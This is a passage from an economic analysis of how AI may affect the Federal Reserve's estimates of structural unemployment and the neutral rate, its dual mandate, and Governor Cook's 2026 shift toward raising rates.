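Their objection also applies to the Stanford study. A gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations shows that employers want fewer young people in some jobs than in others, but not whether national unemployment is structural. Lilien's gaps between industries had the same limitation.

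On this test, the latest figures look healthy. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the share of jobs that were open rose from 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October 2026, while unemployment drifted down. This is movement along the Beveridge curve, as in a normal recovery. When openings were last this high, in May 2024, unemployment was about 4 percent, as it is now, so the curve seems to be roughly where it was. If AI had made the unemployed a worse match for the available jobs, unemployment should now be higher for the same level of openings.

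The increase in openings also came largely from finance and professional services, two of the fields most exposed to AI. Employers in professional and business services added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. But the information industry, which includes software publishers, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October.

Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, more than one for every unemployed person, but hires fell by 104,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Employers who advertise more and hire less may be struggling to find suitable people, or they may be making little effort to fill the jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton, who found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If that is now common, openings overstate demand,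 and the Beveridge curve could shift outward without any real mismatch between workers and jobs. AI would then have made the curve unreliable as a test of whether AI is causing structural unemployment, and it is one of the better tests available.

#### Wages and inflation

Hourly wages rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, down from 3.5 percent a year earlier (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). If u* had risen well above 4 percent, employers would be competing for scarce suitable workers, and wage growth should be speeding up. It slowed over the year as a whole, although Berger puts the annual rate for the latest three months at 3.65 percent.

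A shortage of workers can also show up in one occupation's wages before it affects the average. Cook said in May that wages in specialist construction trades had picked up notably. Weak wages elsewhere are harder to interpret, because fear of AI may be holding them down even where there is no slack.

Inflation was about 3.7 percent in November, after tariffs, energy prices, and demand for chips and other AI equipment had pushed it up during the year. Without those shocks, inflation that high would suggest that the economy had no slack and possibly that u* had risen. If the Phillips curve is as flat as recent estimates suggest, the shocks could easily make a change in u* hard to detect.

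#### Length of unemployment

Unemployed people are staying out of work longer. Half of the unemployed in November had been looking for at least 12.2 weeks, the highest figure in five years, and 28.0 percent had been looking for 27 weeks or more. That share rose from 22.3 percent in December 2024 to 26.0 percent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026).

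Berger thinks these figures mislead. Nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for work for 14 weeks or less. When they leave the count, the long-term share of those who remain rises, even if nobody's search gets any harder. The number of long-term unemployed was about 1.9 million both in November 2025, when they made up 24.3 percent of all unemployed people, and a year later, when they made up 28.0 percent of 6.9 million.

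Berger is right that the labor market hasn't worsened. But the number of long-term unemployed didn't fall during a year of improvement, which could mean that some of them no longer match the jobs on offer. It is too early to tell, because employers tend to hire the long-term unemployed last in any recovery. If their number is still near 1.9 million after another year of falling unemployment, mismatch will look more likely.

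#### Participation

Cook warned in February that labor force participation might fall as AI displaced workers. In November, 61.8 percent of people aged 16 and over were working or looking for work, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported little net change since January.

Rainey notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, but this probably doesn't mean that many people gave up looking for work. The government adopts new population estimates each January without correcting the earlier months, which creates a break in the series. Berger points to an experimental version that removes the break and shows the labor force growing by 337,000. Growth was still much slower than in the year before, when it exceeded 1 million.

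A better check is the share of people of prime working age who have a job, because retirement barely affects it. That share was 80.7 percent in November, unchanged from October. If AI were driving many people out of work and out of the job market, the share should be falling.

#### What a structural rise would look like

The clearest warning would be unemployment rising toward 5 percent while the openings rate stayed near 4.6 percent and wages kept growing at least as fast. Even that would not be conclusive, because openings and unemployment rose together in 2010, and most of the unemployment turned out to be cyclical. It would help to know whether the openings were in jobs that the newly unemployed could do, such as a vacancy for an accountant in a city with many laid-off bookkeepers. Data that detailed are noisy and slow to arrive, so the FOMC would probably have to set the policy rate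 for several months before it knew whether the unemployment was cyclical.

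## What does the maximum-employment mandate ask of the Fed if unemployment stays high?

The Fed's mandate is to aim for the highest employment the economy can sustain with stable prices, whatever unemployment rate that implies. If AI raised the natural rate of unemployment (u*), the Fed could meet its mandate with more people out of work than today. This is a fair reading of the law, but it gives the Fed a lot of discretion, because the FOMC itself estimates how much unemployment is unavoidable.

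### The law and the Fed's interpretation

The mandate is a single sentence in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*. It requires the Board and the FOMC to "maintain long run growth of the monetary and credit aggregates" (the total amounts of money and lending) in line with the economy's potential to produce, in order to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. It does not define maximum employment or rank the three goals.

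Congress added the maximum-employment mandate to the Federal Reserve Act in November 1977, after debating more ambitious plans. The Richmond Fed (2011) recounts that Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, and wanted the government to provide jobs if the country missed them. Section 2A includes neither idea, and the Fed can pursue maximum employment only through money and credit.

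The FOMC explains how it interprets the mandate in a statement it first adopted in 2012 and revised in August 2025. It unanimously reaffirmed the revised version without changes on January 27, 2026, four weeks before Cook's speech, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals"* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) explains that the FOMC sets no employment target because the maximum level changes over time and is "not directly measurable." The FOMC does set a numerical target for inflation, because inflation over the longer run depends mainly on monetary policy. It considers "a wide range of indicators" when judging maximum employment and describes these judgments as uncertain and open to revision.

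The FOMC considers its two goals generally complementary. When they conflict, it promises a "balanced approach" that considers how far employment and inflation are from their goals and how long each may take to return. It also accepts that employment may at times exceed its estimate of the maximum without necessarily threatening price stability, which allows patience like Greenspan's in the late 1990s.

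### How the Fed could succeed with more people out of work

In the example used earlier, AI raises unemployment from 4.3 to 6.3 percent and u* from 4.3 to 5.8 percent. Once the Fed has brought unemployment down to 5.8 percent, it has met its employment goal, because the economy is at maximum employment as the FOMC defines it. At that point, about 2.5 million more people are out of work than before the shock.

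This definition is hard to reconcile with Cook's statement that policymakers would face a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation. If a rise in unemployment added no slack, and inflation was at 2 percent, the Fed would already be meeting both goals, and the balanced approach would not apply. The FOMC could still choose to accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs, but its own interpretation of the mandate would not require it to.

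The estimate of u* also affects what the FOMC does when its goals conflict. Suppose unemployment is 6.3 percent and inflation is 3 percent, with a neutral rate (r*) of 1 percent. If u* is still 4.3 percent, the balanced-approach rule gives a policy rate of 0.5 percent. If u* is 5.8 percent, it gives 3.5 percent. The statement doesn't bind the FOMC to this rule, but any method that weighs the unemployment gap against the inflation gap would also depend on the estimate of u*.

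On the day Cook spoke, Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, suggested that firms might need fewer workers, which would raise the level of unemployment consistent with full employment, according to Action Forex's *Fed's Bostic* (2026). Hoodline's *Atlanta Fed Chief's Stark AI Warning* (2026) reports that he wanted the Fed to take such a shift into account when setting rates, and not to pull unemployment down "artificially" with aggressive cuts.

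Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, has emphasized a different part of the mandate. She thought it would help if people pointed to fast growth while nobody had a job, because "it doesn't say growth; it says labor market." Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025), which quoted her, concluded that the Fed would probably try to cut rates if AI replaced large numbers of workers.

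Axios pointed to a precedent closer to Cook's scenario than the late-1990s boom. After the mild recession of 2001, output recovered but jobs did not, partly because earlier investment in information technology was raising productivity. Unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent in June 2003, in a year when the economy grew 4.3 percent. The Fed cut its policy rate to 1 percent that month and left it there for a year. At the FOMC's August meeting, Governor Ned Gramlich said that a central bank facing a jobless recovery, rising productivity and declining inflation might well have to "respond by lowering interest rates, not raising them."

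Gramlich's case rested partly on declining inflation, which Cook's scenario doesn't include. Her view is also compatible with Daly's. Daly rejected the idea that strong growth excuses the Fed from acting on unemployment, while Cook doubted that acting would work without raising inflation. In May, Cook said she would be prepared to lower rates if the labor market deteriorated, and she made no exception for AI.

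### Can the Fed redefine failure as success?

One objection is that the FOMC both sets interest rates and estimates the level of employment by which others judge the results. If unemployment stayed at 6 percent, it could raise its estimate of u* to 6 percent and report that it had met its mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) notes that the lack of a numerical employment target makes the Fed's performance harder to judge. Members of Congress can check whether inflation was 2 percent, but they have no comparable test for employment.

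This can be a problem even if the Fed acts in good faith. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on how the Fed should prepare for AI, compares early and current estimates of the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Over 111 quarters, the average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 of them the first estimate had the wrong sign.

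The errors also lasted for years. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate showed weaker output relative to potential than economists now see. After the 2008 crisis, estimates of u* mostly made the opposite error and implied too little slack, so the FOMC could have drawn different conclusions from the two measures. The slump itself may have caused part of the revision to the output gap. Economists estimate potential output partly from actual output, so several bad years can lower the estimate and make the shortfall in those years look smaller afterward.

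The usual reply is that Congress never gave the Fed the tools to retrain anyone. The Fed can make credit cheaper, but it can't train the bookkeeper as an electrician or pay her rent while she learns. Jonas (2026), in *Is It Time to Review the Fed's Dual Mandate?*, argues more generally that an institution can be accountable only for goals it can reasonably control.

The Fed lacks the tools to fix a mismatch between workers and jobs, but the FOMC would still need to show, rather than just assert, that the unemployment was structural, meaning that such a mismatch had caused it.

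The FOMC's definition of maximum employment refers to stable prices, so inflation provides one outside check on the committee's estimate of u*. Suppose the committee believes u* is 5.8 percent when it is really 4.3 percent, and holds unemployment there. With anchored expectations and a Phillips curve slope of 0.3, inflation would settle at about 1.55 percent. Years of inflation below target would be good evidence that employment was below its maximum, but shocks like those of 2026 could easily hide an inflation shortfall this small.

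The Fed can also affect maximum employment. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the Fed's economic model, tight policy can keep employment below its maximum for several years. In that time, some of the unemployed may lose skills or contacts, and unemployment that began as cyclical can become structural. The Fed would then have helped cause the rise in u* that appeared to justify keeping policy tight.

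### Barr's three scenarios

Governor Michael Barr explained the difficulty more fully than Cook in a speech on February 17, 2026. He described three paths that AI might take, and the mandate would have different consequences in each.

In the first scenario, AI spreads gradually, though perhaps somewhat faster than earlier technologies such as electricity. Productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s, some occupations disappear and others emerge, and many workers retrain. Real wages rise, and the economy avoids widespread joblessness. The FOMC might have to tolerate a modest, temporary rise in u*, but its job would change little.

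The second scenario is a "jobless boom," in which AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transportation. People find work mainly in a few manual or highly skilled trades, or where customers value human contact. Layoffs rise sharply and unemployment becomes widespread. Over time, many people leave the labor force because they are, in Barr's words, "essentially unemployable." The Fed could then be at maximum employment, as it defines the term, during a social crisis.

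In the third scenario, AI stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or capital, and its boost to productivity is modest and fades. Barr thought the main danger would shift from the labor market to the financial system, as it did when investors overbuilt railroads in the late 19th century and fiber-optic networks in the early 2000s. If an AI bust caused a recession, most of the resulting unemployment would be cyclical, and the mandate would give the Fed a clear reason to cut rates.

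Barr mainly argued that monetary policy can respond to a downturn but "cannot address the structural factors that determine the long-run rates of employment." If AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, he said, unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy, and policies outside the central bank "would certainly be needed." This is firmer than Cook's "may be better suited," but it applies to a more extreme case. Cook's argument depends only on a delay between job losses and job gains, and Barr himself mainly expected the disruption to be painful but relatively short.

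Barr also warned that policymakers might struggle to tell in real time whether a change was structural or cyclical. Under his first point, the FOMC should hold back if unemployment is structural, but the committee may not know that for some time, and Barr did not say what it should do in the meantime. Waiting could hurt people entering the workforce, because research Barr cited shows that those who start their careers in a weak labor market can earn less for years afterward.

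### People who stop looking for work

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it can stay low even if AI displaces many workers who then stop looking. If 59 of 100 adults have jobs and 3 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 3/62, or 4.8 percent. If 2 more people lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate rises only to 3/60, or 5 percent, while the share of adults with jobs falls from 59 to 57 percent.

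| | In the labor force | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62 | 59 | 3 | 4.8% |
| Two lose their jobs and keep looking | 62 | 57 | 5 | 8.1% |
| Two lose their jobs and stop looking | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5.0% |
| One of the other three also gives up | 59 | 57 | 2 | 3.4% |

The same loss of jobs can produce an unemployment rate of 8.1 percent or 3.4 percent, depending on how many people keep looking for work. The United States has roughly 275 million people aged 16 and over, so losing 2 jobs per 100 adults would mean about 5.5 million fewer people at work. If all 5.5 million stopped looking, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

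In an explanation for the public, the Federal Reserve treats the highest sustainable employment and the lowest sustainable unemployment as the same thing. They usually go together but could diverge in a jobless boom. Congress named employment in the law, so the fall from 59 people at work to 57 is the more relevant figure.

Inflation might not reveal the problem either. People who have stopped looking for work don't compete for jobs, so they do little to hold down wages. Unemployment could return to 4.3 percent with inflation at 2 percent, and the economy would seem to have recovered. To claim success, the FOMC would have to argue that the maximum level of employment had fallen. It should be slow to make that argument, since many people who had left the labor force after the 2008 crisis found work once demand was strong enough.

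The FOMC may get little warning from the headline figures. Money and Banking cites a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 in which economists forecast the effects of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Their median unemployment forecasts varied little across the three scenarios, and they expected most of the effect on labor force participation to take decades.

Money and Banking suggests tracking how workers move between employment, unemployment and being out of the labor force. In the example, these figures would show two people going straight from having a job to not looking for one, which barely changes the unemployment rate. Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura have used such data to separate slack from changes in the sustainable unemployment rate.

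### Proposals to change the mandate

The main proposal in Congress, H.R. 5396, would make price stability the Fed's only goal, though it has little to do with AI. The House Financial Services Committee marked up the bill in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, its supporters argue that the Fed can control inflation over the medium term but cannot influence employment in the long run. That argument would become more persuasive if AI caused lasting structural unemployment. Jonas, who favors at least reconsidering the mandate, thinks the politics are unfavorable and notes that a 2010 bill from then-congressman Mike Pence made no progress.

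A single mandate would make little difference in Cook's purest case, where there is no slack, because the Fed already interprets its current mandate as not requiring it to push unemployment lower in that case. The change would matter more if AI caused some slack while a different shock kept inflation above target. The Fed could then give less weight to the people a rate cut would help. It would also no longer have to explain to Congress why it thought employment was at its maximum.

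*A Dual Mandate Can Support Price Stability* (2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper, argues that the employment goal also helps to stabilize prices. Because employment recovers slowly, a central bank with an employment goal supports the economy for longer after a slump, which makes inflation less volatile when demand changes. The paper also finds that a dual mandate can work like a policy of targeting average inflation after a demand shock, but not after a supply shock. Its argument therefore applies more to an AI slump caused by weak spending than to the mismatch that worried Cook.

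Others want the Fed to clarify its priorities without a new law. Warsh said in August that maximum employment and price stability do not conflict and that the Fed is responsible for both. But Wong and Woods (2026), in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment*, thought he was leaning toward price stability. Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, argues that the Fed has chosen to put price stability first when the goals conflict and should state that priority in writing.

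The proposals that do respond to AI are about how the Fed estimates maximum employment. Money and Banking proposes that the FOMC publish the past errors in its estimates of u* alongside each new estimate, including the periods when the estimates pointed in the wrong direction. It also proposes that the Fed name in advance the evidence that would change its view of AI's effects, and report on that evidence regularly. These changes are modest, but they answer the objection about redefining failure better than a new mandate would, since they would make it harder for the FOMC to raise its estimate of u* merely because unemployment had stayed high.

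In his Jackson Hole speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) judged that unemployment of 4.1 percent was consistent with full employment, and said a task force on productivity and jobs would help the Fed think about AI's longer-term effects. The task force's leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft (Federal Reserve, 2026). All three have ties to companies with a stake in AI, which is a reason to examine their conclusions about displacement carefully.

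Participants at the task force's November 16 conference still disagreed about how much AI would change jobs and growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Warsh has said the task force's recommendations will not affect current interest rate decisions. The FOMC reviews its statement every January, so it could revise its account of maximum employment as early as January 2027.

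## Has AI given the Fed a reason to cut rates or to raise them?

So far, AI has given the Fed more reason to raise interest rates than to cut them. Firms are spending heavily on data centers and chips, which adds to demand and inflation now, while most of the productivity gains that could hold prices down are still to come. Cook raised this possibility in February when she discussed AI's effect on the neutral rate (r*), the second of her two issues for monetary policy. In September she voted to raise the policy rate.

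### Why AI may be raising the neutral rate

At the neutral rate, people want to save as much as firms want to invest, with the economy at full employment. If firms want to invest more than people want to save, total spending exceeds what the economy can produce and inflation rises. A higher interest rate prevents this by discouraging some investment and encouraging saving.

Cook thought AI might be raising r*. Businesses were investing heavily in data centers and chips because they expected productivity gains, even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. If investment booms at rates that would once have held it back, r* may be higher than before the pandemic, though Cook said only that this was possible.

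Suppose people save 20 percent of national income and firms invest the same amount when the real interest rate is 1 percent. Each one-point rise in that rate increases saving by 1 percent of national income and reduces investment by the same amount. AI then makes firms want to invest an extra 1 percent of national income. R*, the real rate that balances saving and investment, rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, because the half-point increase adds 0.5 percent of national income to saving and removes the same amount from investment.

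The example's extra 1 percent of national income is plausible. In May, Cook said companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans and had carried out only a small part of them. $1.5 trillion is about 5 percent of one year's US output, so spending it over five years would take roughly 1 percent of output a year. The effect on r* could be smaller than in the example, because some AI projects replace other investment and foreign savers finance part of the spending.

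Barr described a second way for AI to raise r*. If households expect AI to raise their wages, they may save less today. In the standard growth model, this gives:

r* = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how impatient people are to spend, and θ measures how strongly they prefer to keep their spending steady over time. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of growth raises r* by one point. Barr cited a study estimating that over the next decade AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth (the part of economic growth not explained by more labor and capital). If consumption growth rose by the same amount, r* would rise by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

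Barr modestly raised his long-run estimate of r* in 2025 because of higher productivity. But he also pointed out that AI could merely make up for the fading gains from earlier technologies, leaving growth (g) at its usual rate. AI's effect on growth would then only keep r* from falling.

### Why the neutral rate could fall later

Cook said the rise in r* could reverse once firms and workers had more fully realized the productivity gains. She did not explain why, and her claim seems to conflict with the growth model, in which higher productivity growth raises r*. Whether the rise reverses depends on whether AI raises the level of productivity or its long-run growth rate.

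If AI eventually makes the economy 10 percent more productive and then adds nothing further, growth is about one percentage point higher for a decade and then returns to normal. By then, firms have built their data centers and mainly need to replace worn-out equipment, so both reasons for a higher r* disappear. But if AI keeps speeding up the discovery of new ideas, as Cook hoped in the same speech, growth could stay higher and so could r*.

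Her other reason for a later fall in r* was inequality. If well-off people receive a larger share of income, total saving rises because they save more of what they earn. Suppose AI moves 1 percent of national income from workers who spend 85 cents of each dollar to shareholders who spend 35 cents. Saving rises by 0.5 percent of national income, which lowers r* by a quarter point in the example. Moving 2 percent would cancel the half-point increase from AI investment.

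Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a similar path, with a higher real rate during the investment boom and a lower one afterward. AI could therefore give the Fed good reason to raise rates now and to cut them some years later.

The Fed risks missing the turning point and leaving policy too tight. Investment can drop within a few months if investors lose confidence, while economists usually need years of data to notice a change in r*.

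### What a change in the neutral rate does to the policy rate

The balanced-approach rule introduced earlier adds r* to its other terms, so a one-point rise in r* raises the prescribed rate by one point. When inflation is 2 percent and unemployment equals its natural rate, the rule prescribes a policy rate of 3 percent if r* is 1 percent and 4 percent if r* is 2 percent.

If the Fed missed that rise and kept using an r* of 1 percent, policy would be too loose. As with the misjudged u* of the 1970s, inflation would rise until the rule offset the error. In this case, it would rise by 2 points, to 4 percent.

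Cook presented r* and AI-driven unemployment as separate issues, but a higher r* strengthens her argument about unemployment. In the earlier example, AI raises unemployment to 6.3 percent and u* to 5.8 percent, and the rule lowers the policy rate from 3 to 2 percent because half a point of the unemployment is slack. If AI investment has also raised r* from 1 to 2 percent, the rule gives 3 percent, the same as before unemployment rose, so the Fed would not cut despite the slack.

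Higher productivity can also lower inflation, which pushes the prescribed rate down. The rule multiplies a change in inflation by 1.5. If AI lowers inflation by 0.5 percentage points, the prescribed rate falls by 0.75 points, and a 0.75-point rise in r* would cancel that. So while AI is holding inflation down, it justifies a lower policy rate only if it raises r* by less than 1.5 times the reduction in inflation.

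### The argument for lower rates

President Trump has said he believes AI can recreate the 1990s boom, and Warsh, his choice to lead the Fed, argued before taking the job that AI could help bring interest rates down. According to Irwin, Warsh sees AI-driven productivity as a positive supply shock, meaning the economy can produce more at the same cost. That would let it grow faster without inflation.

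The figures on labor costs support this view. In July, Cook said output per hour had grown by about 2.5 percent a year over the previous two years. Hourly wages have recently grown by 3 to 3.5 percent a year, so labor cost per unit of output has probably risen by only about 0.5 to 1 percent a year. Cook said most measures of wage growth looked consistent with 2 percent inflation. If the other causes of inflation fade and wage growth does not speed up, inflation could fall quickly, and the Fed could have good reason to cut rates.

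It is less clear that AI caused the stronger productivity growth. Barr dated the growth to the pandemic, when a worker shortage led firms to invest in labor-saving technology and many new businesses opened. He thought AI might have contributed more recently, but its use was still fairly limited. If productivity grew for other reasons, AI's effect may be still to come, or the recent pace may not last.

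Slow growth in labor costs also didn't stop inflation from rising in 2026. Cook said in July that prices of core goods, which exclude food and energy, rose at an annual pace of about 5 percent in the first half of the year. They had been falling before the pandemic. She blamed spending on AI infrastructure for significant price increases in chips, other high-tech equipment, software and utilities.

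Before the AI build-out became a large source of inflation, Cook had warned against relying on AI to hold down prices. American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation* reports on an August 2025 panel where she said that productivity gains "may not come fast enough" to offset an inflationary trade policy. At the time, Trump administration officials often discussed gains from AI, and many also favored higher tariffs. Cook's point applies to any plan that counts on future productivity to offset current inflation, though she was not criticizing a specific policy.

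Barr reached the firmest conclusion at the Fed. He said the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates" because he expected AI to raise demand for capital, reduce household saving and possibly add to inflation in the short run, for example if data centers needed more electricity than the grid could deliver.

Barr's conclusion follows if AI mainly raises investment and expected growth. It is weaker if AI also displaces many workers and shifts income to people who save more, because the neutral interest rate (r*) could then fall and some of the unemployment would be slack. Barr discussed displacement and inequality in the same speech but left them out of this argument.

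### What matters more than the neutral rate

Disagreement about r* can't by itself explain why one person would want to cut rates in 2026 and another to raise them. The more important question was whether inflation would come down without a rate increase. Core inflation was 3.3 percent in the year to June, and unemployment was close to most estimates of u*. The table shows the interest rate that the balanced-approach rule gives with core inflation at 3.3 percent and at 2 percent.

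| Estimate of r* | Policy rate with inflation at 3.3 percent | Policy rate with inflation at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.95 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 4.95 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 percent | 5.95 percent | 4 percent |

The policy rate was a little above 3.5 percent at the start of the year. With inflation at 3.3 percent, the Fed would need to raise it even if r* was zero. With inflation at 2 percent, the Fed could cut the rate if r* was 1 percent but would need to raise it if r* was 2 percent.

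So someone who favored a cut in mid-2026 needed to believe that inflation would soon fall by itself, no matter how low they thought r* was. AI could help lower inflation, but only if its productivity gains arrived soon.

Irwin reports that at Jackson Hole on August 28, Warsh called AI "potentially a new factor of production," comparable to labor and capital, and asked whether it would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He did not claim to know the answer. His task force on productivity and jobs is due to make recommendations by the end of the year.

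In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, delivered at Stanford on November 12, Daly (2026) said the country had a "technology-driven growth boom," but that productivity growth was not yet on the scale of the boom that followed electrification. She wanted to focus on AI's effects within the "narrow window" that monetary policymakers have to consider, rather than on what it will eventually do. A technology that transforms the economy in 15 years may still be inflationary in the period that matters for the next rate decision.

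Daly's comparison used a 10-year average of productivity growth, which responds slowly to recent changes. If productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year for eight years and then by 2.5 percent a year for two, the average would be only 1.7 percent. Her chart is good evidence that AI has not yet had a long-lasting effect as large as electrification's, but it cannot rule out that such an effect had recently started.

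A week later, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said AI investment was adding to demand and inflation pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He was also uncertain about the timing and size of the productivity gains. Jefferson, Daly, Cook and Warsh all expect or hope for large gains eventually, but they have been much less willing to say when those gains will arrive.

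### How Cook came to support a rate increase

At Stanford on May 27, Cook estimated that inflation had been 3.8 percent over the year to April, up from 2.9 percent in December. Gasoline prices had jumped because of the conflict in Iran. Core inflation was about 3.3 percent, the highest since 2023, and electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent in a year.

She still favored holding the policy rate steady. Tariffs should raise prices only once, and forecasters expected oil prices to fall by the end of the year, so she thought inflation would probably start to decline without a rate increase. But she was prepared to raise rates if inflation did not decline in a timely way, and to lower them if the labor market deteriorated.

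The FOMC left the policy rate unchanged in June, and Cook voted with the rest of the committee. On July 15, she compared its decisions to a seesaw, with the risks to employment on one side and the risks to inflation on the other. She said the employment side had been slightly heavier a year earlier, but the inflation side was now clearly heavier because of two price shocks she had not expected, the conflict in the Middle East and the AI build-out.

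Cook also thought the risks to employment had eased. She still considered job losses from AI a significant risk, but no greater than a year before, and said the worst predictions had not come true. The economy was growing faster than forecasters had expected, partly because of data centers.

After the Fed held rates again at the end of July, Cook (2026), in *Outlook for the U.S. and Alaskan Economies*, gave three reasons for having waited: the effects of the 2025 tariffs would soon drop out of the 12-month inflation figures, oil prices would probably fall, and chip makers would adjust to the surge in demand, easing some of the pressure from AI. But she said that after five years of above-target inflation, the Fed could not safely wait as long as it might in other circumstances.

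She soon voted for an increase. Saphir reported for Reuters that the FOMC voted unanimously in September to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to support a "timelier" return to 2 percent inflation. Warsh therefore voted for the increase too, despite his optimism about AI in the long run.

In a September 28 speech, Cook said that the rate increase was a response to high inflation and that later decisions would depend on the data. According to Irwin, she also said she expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly "within the next few years," but not in time to offset the pressure building in late 2026. For now, AI seemed to be delaying inflation's return to 2 percent.

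On October 1, she told New York Fed President John Williams that AI's upward pressure on inflation was one of her main concerns for 2027. Saphir reports that she worried about when productivity would start to lower inflation and where the next supply bottlenecks would appear. Inflation by the Fed's preferred measure was 3.4 percent in August, lower than in June but still well above target.

Cook was still concerned about inflation in November. She told the annual conference of Chile's central bank on November 20 that economic conditions did not allow the Fed the "luxury" of being patient, according to *Gobernadora de la Fed, Lisa Cook, destacó que Chile está en una* (Arancibia, 2026).

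### Can higher rates deal with AI inflation?

Cook does not want the Fed to respond to every price that AI pushes up. On September 28, she distinguished between the prices of chips, computers and software and the costs that spread from AI to the rest of the economy. When demand shifts toward chips, their price should rise relative to other prices, then ease as supply catches up. She said it could be a mistake to use interest rates to counter that increase because "our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors."

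Rising costs are more worrying when they spread beyond AI. Data center builders need electricians, concrete and power, and so do housing developers and factories. If data center builders bid up those costs, other industries pay more too, and a higher policy rate can limit the increase by reducing total spending.

But higher rates may reduce other spending before they reduce AI investment. In her August speech, Cook said business investment had grown at an annual rate of 10 percent in the first half of the year, while residential investment had edged down by about 3 percent. Technology firms that expect huge profits from AI may hardly notice an extra quarter point on their loans, but a family looking for a mortgage will. A rate increase could ease the labor shortage by reducing home construction, which would make electricians available for data centers, but households and home builders would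 bear much of the burden.

This doesn't make the September increase a mistake. The Fed is responsible for overall inflation, and when chip prices rise faster than other prices, those other prices have to rise more slowly for inflation to average 2 percent. But this does suggest the Fed should be careful about raising rates repeatedly while it waits for AI investment to respond.

Cook has also become less confident about ignoring supply shocks. Central banks have usually "looked through" a jump in oil prices, because a higher policy rate cannot produce more oil but can put people out of work. On October 1, she said the best response might now be different, depending on which sectors the shocks affected. She had given part of the reason in July, when she said that after years of high inflation, firms may set prices based on how high inflation has been, whatever caused it. Several temporary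 shocks in a row could then have a lasting effect.

Unlike an oil shock, the AI build-out creates demand as well as shortages. The Fed has a stronger case for raising rates to curb excess demand than in response to a war that disrupts oil supplies. This difference is easy to overlook because Cook often discusses AI spending alongside tariffs and energy as a price shock.

### Does Cook's readiness to cut fit her February argument?

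In February, Cook warned that rate cuts might not help against AI-driven unemployment. In May, she said she would consider lower rates if the labor market deteriorated. The two statements are compatible if the deterioration comes from weak demand. The first danger to jobs she mentioned in May was that the Middle East conflict could reduce output and spending. Unemployment from that source would be slack, which the Fed usually addresses by cutting rates.

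Cook's February argument is harder to reconcile with her later remarks if AI is the cause of the unemployment. In May, she listed AI among the dangers to the labor market without making an exception for it. In July, she described a seesaw and put AI-related job losses on the employment side, where more weight makes a rate cut more appropriate. But under her February reasoning, unemployment that adds no slack would give the Fed little reason to cut.

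Cook may expect AI to cause a mixture of structural and cyclical unemployment, which would then count on the employment side, but with less weight than unemployment from an ordinary recession. That would be a sensible position, and a more cautious version of the one she held in August 2025, when she called the unemployment rate "still a good indicator of slack" but said the Fed needed to look at other measures too. In her speeches in May, July and August 2026, she did not explain how she would divide a rise in unemployment between structural and cyclical causes.

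Cook's distinction between chip prices and wider inflation suggests one way to judge when a rate cut would help with AI-driven unemployment. If AI displaced workers in a few occupations while spending stayed strong, education and workforce policy could target the problem better than a rate cut. If those workers then spent less and firms in other industries started to lay people off, lower rates would be more useful. Cook has applied this reasoning to inflation but not clearly to unemployment.

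The choice would be difficult if unemployment rose before inflation had fallen. Suppose unemployment reached 5 percent with core inflation still at 3.3 percent and r* at 1 percent. If u* was still 4.2 percent, the balanced-approach rule would give a policy rate of 3.35 percent, which would probably mean a cut. If AI had raised u* to 5 percent, the rule would give 4.95 percent, which would probably mean an increase.

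## Can education and retraining do what rate cuts cannot?

Retraining can move displaced workers into jobs that employers are struggling to fill, which a rate cut cannot do. On a large enough scale, this would lower the natural rate of unemployment (u*). But the average US training program raises a participant's chance of having a job by only two or three percentage points, and federal training vouchers reach about 200,000 people a year. A few programs that work closely with employers do much better, mostly by getting people into better-paid jobs. Cook said that education and workforce policy might suit AI-driven unemployment better than rate cuts, but she named no program, so the record of existing programs is the best test of her suggestion.

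### How training could lower the natural rate

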